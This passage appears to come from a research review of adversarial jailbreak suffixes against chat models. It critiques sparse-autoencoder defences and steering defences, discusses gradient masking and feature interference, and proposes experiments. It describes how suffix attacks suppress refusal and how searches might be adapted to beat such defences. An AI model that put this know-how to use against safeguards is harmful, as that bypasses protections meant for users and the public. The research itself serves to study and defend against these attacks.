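| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
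| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Saiyed and colleagues report that the median success rate of suffixes made for the model under attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. Their bibliography credits several well-known papers to the wrong authors, so their figures are worth checking against their own tables. The medians in the table above are 53.2% and 20.0%, close enough to the reported figures. In one caption, they attribute the fall to suffixes carried over from the unaltered models, but the median success rate of those suffixes on the altered models is about 14%.

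More importantly, the altered models also gave fewer harmful answers to requests without a suffix, with the average success rate falling from 30.9% to 16.0%. Adding a suffix raised the rate by about 28 percentage points in the unaltered models and by about 7 in the altered ones. The autoencoders therefore weakened the suffixes, but around two-fifths of the fall in the success rate for requests with a suffix also occurs without one. Some of the fall may reflect worse writing, because a grader does not count a garbled answer as harmful.

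### Sparsity and depth

Saiyed and colleagues then varied the number of active features. They used suffixes made for the unaltered Gemma-2 9B, which succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model, and tested them with five autoencoders at the same layer. The success rate was 0.9% with 11 active features, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310.

The same trend appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, but it rests on very few cases. The success rate was 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256, or about one successful request compared with five. In the main experiment, 22.5% of these attacks succeeded with a different autoencoder at the same layer of the same model. The choice of autoencoder therefore seems to matter more in Llama than the number of active features.

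Interference predicts the Gemma trend less clearly than it seems to. The trend appears to fit because an autoencoder with 11 active features drops nearly all the weak ones, while one with 310 keeps many of them. But interference affects the autoencoder too. In the earlier illustration, an encoder that reads features by projection would assign refusal 0.44 and most of the 100 opposing features about 1. If it could keep only 11 features, it would discard refusal before the opposing features, and the model would still comply. Trained encoders can separate features better than projection does, but nobody has measured how well they do so on suffixes.

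Loss of information alone would produce the same trend. A sparser autoencoder generally reconstructs activations less accurately, and many machine-generated strings fail when a single token changes, so almost any disturbance might stop these strings from working. Developers also train autoencoders mostly on ordinary text, so an autoencoder may reconstruct a nonsense suffix's activations especially badly. If it does, the suffix will stop working, whatever mechanism it relied on.

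One could separate the two explanations by disturbing the activations by the same amount without making them sparse. Saiyed and colleagues did not run this control, but they cite a defence by Hase and others that adds random noise to a model's input vectors and involves no sparsity. It cut the success rate of the 2023 attack on Vicuna from 94% to 0%. This shows that suffixes can fail without any removal of weak features, but it is not a matched comparison, because the noise and the reconstruction errors may differ greatly in size.

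Random noise of equal size would still be an imperfect control. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that reconstruction errors, unlike random noise, have structure, and that deleting them from a model's main activations can severely disrupt the model. A better set of controls would also include a compression method that is equally inaccurate but not sparse.

The results by layer don't favour interference either. The table shows how often suffixes made for the unaltered Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B succeeded with the autoencoder at different depths. Without an autoencoder, the suffixes succeeded on Qwen 58.8% of the time.

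| Gemma-2 9B layer | Success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B layer | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 11 | 11.0 |
| 30 | 8.1 | 19 | 32.4 |
| 35 | 51.4 | 23 | 59.6 |

An autoencoder in an early layer garbles the suffix before the post-instruction tokens have collected much information from it. By a late layer, attention has already moved that information, so garbling the suffix there has less effect. This pattern fits both attention hijacking and interference in the early or middle layers, but it counts against the idea that weak features in the last layers keep the refusal reading low.

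Inserting an autoencoder early has side effects, which Saiyed and colleagues measure by how often the altered model gives harmful answers to plain requests. With the autoencoder at layer 5 of Gemma, this happened 12.2% of the time. They call this an increase, which it is relative to autoencoders at other layers, but the unaltered model's rate was 29.6%. In Llama, the rate was highest, at 23.9%, with the autoencoder at a late layer. They recommend middle layers as a compromise. It is hard to tell from these rates whether the model still answers ordinary questions well. Measuring that would also help to show how much information each autoencoder destroys.

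The autoencoders had less effect on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts from public collections. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one grader, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. Losing weak features would reduce the success of nonsense suffixes more than that of other jailbreaks if the suffixes depend more on those features, but also if they are simply more fragile.

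### Whether the defence only hinders the search

Information lost in the autoencoder can explain why existing suffixes fail on an altered model, but not why a new search against that model does badly, since the new search can look for strings whose effect survives the autoencoder. Few such strings may exist, or the search may be hampered by gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the signal that a search follows without removing the model's weakness.

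The 2023 search uses gradients, which estimate how each possible change to the suffix would affect the chance of the desired opening. Saiyed and colleagues deny that their defence masks gradients, because the search can still compute them through the autoencoder. But their own measurements suggest that the defence made the gradients a worse guide to which changes would help.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps of the search rose from 0.50 in the unaltered model to 0.80 in the altered one. They interpret this as stagnation, in which the gradients keep pointing in nearly the same direction and the search makes little progress. The search's error, which falls as the desired opening becomes more probable, was 31% higher on average in the altered model. In Gemma-2 9B, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the error was 62% higher.

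The success rates also suggest that the search for suffixes stalled on the altered models. On the altered Llama 8B, suffixes made for the unaltered model succeeded 22.5% of the time, but those made for the altered model succeeded only 14.2% of the time. For Llama 70B, the figures were 18.1% and 5.5%. A search that worked properly would have found suffixes at least as good as those made for the unaltered models. In both Llama models and in Mistral, the suffixes made for the altered model succeeded no more often than the request alone.

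The results for Gemma were different. On the altered 9B model, new suffixes succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 9.2% for borrowed ones and 1.8% for plain requests. The search found suffixes that work even with the autoencoder in place, so much of the model's weakness remains without e.

Saiyed and colleagues also ran the search for three times as long on 50 requests. The suffixes made for the altered Llama then succeeded on the unaltered model 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the original search had evidently stopped well before finding the best strings it could. The researchers do not report the matching figure for the altered model, which is needed to judge the defence. They stress that borrowed suffixes did not benefit from the longer search, but that result tests fragility, not whether an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can beat it.

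Saiyed and colleagues tried BEAST, a search that avoids the problem because it doesn't use gradients. Its median success rate fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. But even on the unaltered models, its suffixes succeeded only 20.4% of the time on average, less often than the same requests with no suffix, so the fall is weak evidence about effective suffixes.

### The features that suffixes share

Saiyed and colleagues looked for the same dictionary entries in suffixes made for different models. They ran the suffixes through one model's autoencoder, listed the most active entries for each, and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

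J = (number of entries on both lists) / (number of entries on either list)

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It averaged 0.36 for pairs of suffixes and 0.09 for a suffix paired with a random text. With lists of 100 entries, those averages correspond to about 53 and 17 shared entries. The researchers conclude that attacks converge on a common set of features, and that this explains why suffixes transfer between models.

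A comparison in their appendix undermines the conclusion. The low figure of 0.09 shows that suffixes and random texts activate different features, but pairs of random texts had an average index of 0.33, almost the same as pairs of suffixes. In Gemma and Mistral, suffixes were about as similar to each other as random texts were, or slightly less so. Suffixes were clearly more similar only in Llama, with an index of 0.37 for the 2023 search and 0.46 for BEAST, compared with 0.28 for random texts.

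Suffixes transferred poorly between unaltered models, so there is little transfer for shared features to explain. When Saiyed and colleagues tried suffixes from one unaltered model on another, the median success rate was 8.75%, compared with 25.6% for plain requests to the same six models. On the whole, a suffix from another model seems to have made a harmful answer less likely, which agrees with the poor transfer that Meade and colleagues found.

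Even a reliable overlap between suffixes would not favour interference as the explanation. An attacker who needs 100 weakly opposed features can choose from tens of thousands, so two suffixes could both work by interference and share few features. A small number of genuine cues for compliance would be more likely to appear in every successful string. The index doesn't measure what the entries mean or whether they oppose refusal. It also doesn't measure how many features are active, because each comparison uses a fixed number of the most active entries, between 59 and 135.

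### Steering with sparse features

An autoencoder can also guide a defence without discarding anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the activations at a harmful request's tokens with and without a jailbreak around it. They picked the dictionary entries that changed most consistently, then shifted those entries back towards their usual values while the model answered. They tested this on four chat models against thirteen kinds of jailbreak.

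The thirteen attacks were role-play scenarios, format tricks, persuasion, split-up words, and repeated rewriting of the request by a second language model. None was a nonsense suffix. The selection step could not have used suffixes as training examples, because it depends on changes at the request's own tokens. A suffix comes after those tokens and so cannot affect them.

Unlike Saiyed and colleagues, Assogba and colleagues add the reconstruction error e back after shifting the selected entries. This matters for interference because weak features that the autoencoder misses stay in the activation. They show that, for any fixed setting, the procedure is equivalent to adding the same vector to every activation, so the autoencoder helps to choose that vector but is unnecessary afterwards.

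The choice seems good. The researchers scored safety from 0 to 100 and allowed each of three measures of usefulness to drop by at most 10 points. Within that limit, safety rose from 67.5 to 74.1 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.3 to 70.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. A vector computed directly from the activations, without an autoencoder, gave safety scores of 67.4 and 57.3. The advantage was smaller in the two Gemma models, at 2.9 and 0.4 points.

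Assogba and colleagues suggest that superposition explains why many defences do collateral damage, since pushing on one behaviour disturbs others whose directions overlap with it. Their results are compatible with this, including the finding that effective steering often takes tens to hundreds of entries. But steering many entries at once still pushes the model along one direction and, like steering against shifted concepts, could restore refusal regardless of what had suppressed it.

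### Overlaps between apparently unrelated features

The interference hypothesis assumes that strengthening one feature affects the output as if an unrelated feature had become stronger, in proportion to their overlap. Gong, Lai and colleagues tested this directly in *Signal in the Noise* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used two small, early language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries.

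They measured the overlap between two entries as the cosine similarity of their directions. To judge whether entries were related in meaning, they had a language model label each one and compared the labels. They then paired randomly chosen target entries with entries that had unrelated labels. For each pair, they pushed the activation along the unrelated entry's direction and measured whether the model's next-word prediction moved towards words that go with the target.

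The push did move the model's output, and the movement was larger when the overlap was larger. This held after the researchers controlled for any remaining similarity between the labels. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M, and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B it fell between the two on the researchers' main measure. A push along one direction changes the reading along an overlapping one by simple geometry, and the experiment shows that this change also carries through the later layers to the model's output.

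These overlaps are far larger than those in the illustration of many small effects. In models as narrow as these two, random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, and the highest band in the experiment began at 0.4. An overlap ten times the typical size may well have a reason behind it. Gong and colleagues looked for reasons in 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs that both models share, and at least one of two language models identified a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In one pair, an entry for playing cards overlapped with an entry for economists, apparently because one of the economists is named Card. In a separate test, a language model was given two pairs with equally dissimilar labels and had to choose the more closely related pair. It chose the one with more overlap 64.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

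Some apparently unrelated features have a real link that their labels miss, such as a shared word. Pushing a model's representations along such features is closer to using a brittle cue than to pure interference. For the remaining pairs, nobody knows whether the overlap is arbitrary or reflects a connection that neither people nor models have identified.

Other interventions fit the overlap account less well. Gong and colleagues also pushed activations along gradients computed from words that strongly activate an entry. This had about ten times the effect of pushing along the entry's own direction, but the effect hardly depended on overlap, and the gradients of unrelated entries worked better than those of the target. In a third method, the researchers put fragments that strongly activate the overlapping entry in front of the prompt. This method is the closest to an adversarial suffix because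 it changes only the text. It shifted predictions moderately, and more when overlap was higher.

They then used text fragments from the two small models on three larger chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. They counted how often words of a chosen type entered the 30 most probable next words. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Type of word | Text for strongly overlapping features | Text for weakly overlapping features | Random text |
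|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Emotions | 44.9 | 40.6 | 40.4 |
| Places | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Colours | 19.1 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| Times | 36.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |

Across eight types of word and three models, text for strongly overlapping features beat random text in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the average advantage was only about 1.5 percentage points. Even in Pythia-70M, one of the models that the overlaps came from, random text did better for the people and science word types. Different models do seem to arrange their features somewhat similarly, but the similarity here is much too weak to explain why a single suffix could defeat refusals on several commercial chatbots.

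In a conference slide, Gong and colleagues describe feature interference as a way to covertly manipulate a model, but none of their tests involved refusal. The two small models had never learned to refuse. On the larger ones, they measured changes in the next word and, for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They also pushed along one feature in one layer at a time, whereas the suffix hypothesis requires many features to act together.

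### Changing the amount of superposition

All these interventions act on a trained model and leave the directions of its features unchanged. No published study seems to have varied the amount of superposition in language models and compared their resistance to suffixes. No one appears to have measured superposition in a language model before and after adversarial training, either.

The second measurement would be easier because adversarially trained language models already exist. Assogba and colleagues trained several for comparison, using a method that disturbs a model's activations and trains it to answer safely anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised safety from 67.5 to 99.8 but cut the combined usefulness score from 84.2 to 35.9. If such a model had less superposition, this might be because it had lost abilities and the features behind them. Elimadi saw this in small networks, where the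 total amount a network could represent fell along with superposition. The training was also brief and changed the model only through small added matrices, so it may have altered how later layers use the features without rearranging the features themselves.

**A test on existing models.** A cleaner version of the experiment by Saiyed and colleagues needs no new training. A researcher would borrow the step from Assogba and colleagues that keeps the reconstruction error, and delete only the weak entries:

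new activation = old activation − the sum, over every weak entry, of strength × direction

The researcher would delete the weak entries at the suffix and post-instruction tokens, leaving the request alone. One control would subtract a random vector of the same length. Another would delete a few strong entries that have the same total length but no link to refusal or compliance. If the attack works through many small effects, deleting the weak entries should restore refusal far more often than either control. The researcher would also ask harmless questions with known answers to check whether the model still works.

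This test would miss features too weak for the dictionary to represent, because they would remain in e. A second round could delete e as well, again with controls of the same size. The researcher should also repeat everything with several dictionaries, because two of them performed so differently at the same layer of Llama.

Changing superposition itself requires training new models, which could be small. Width is the obvious property to vary. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 values per activation halves the typical overlap between random directions, from 1/32 to 1/64. Lowering a refusal reading by 1 would then take 64 features at strength 1, each with a typical-sized negative overlap with the refusal direction, instead of 32. But a wider model may also store more features, so a difference in robustness would be hard to attribute to the smaller overlap.

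Changes to the architecture raise similar problems. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Kong and others that splits each neuron into several sparser ones without adding weights. The neurons then respond to fewer unrelated things, but the feature directions don't necessarily overlap less. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

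A more informative experiment would remove only the overlaps with refusal and leave total superposition almost unchanged. A researcher could train small transformers on an artificial language with a known list of features and a rule for which requests the model must refuse. In one group of models, a training penalty would keep every unrelated feature at right angles to the direction along which later layers read refusal. This takes up only one dimension, so the other features can still overlap with each other in the rest. In a second group, the same penalty would instead keep other features at right angles to the direction for a feature unrelated to refusal. A third group would have no penalty. Each group would need several models with different random starting values.

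Before any attack, the researcher would check that all the groups refuse forbidden requests equally often and perform equally well otherwise. They should also measure the overlaps after training, rather than assume them from the penalty. Measuring the overlaps requires no autoencoder in this artificial setting, but repeating the study with ordinary text would require one. The researcher could then use Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features to track total superposition, though not the overlaps with refusal.

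The attack needs as much care as the training. Searches on the same model yield suffixes of very different strength, so each model would need many searches. The researcher should also try every suffix on every other model. If suffixes found on other models work better on a model than those found on it directly, the search on that model has stalled, and a low success rate is not evidence of robustness. This apparently happened with the altered Llama models. Requests with random strings attached and requests with no suffix would provide the baselines.

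*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the three most and three least successful suffixes on several chat models. The most successful ones greatly reduced the activation's similarity to the refusal direction, while the least successful barely changed it. The size of this change could measure how close a failed suffix came to working, which would help when most attacks fail and success rates can't distinguish between them. Ideally, the projection onto the refusal direction would be reported too, because other features can dilute the similarity but not the projection.

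If suffixes work by interfering with the refusal reading, they should do much worse on the models where that reading is protected, and about equally well on the other two groups. If they rely on genuine cues for compliance, protection should make little difference, because such cues would change the strength of the refusal feature itself. Protection would also make little difference if suffixes work by drawing attention away from the request. Testing whether interference causes that loss of attention would require another group of models, with the same penalty applied inside the attention heads, between the features of unrelated tokens and the queries that match harmful content.
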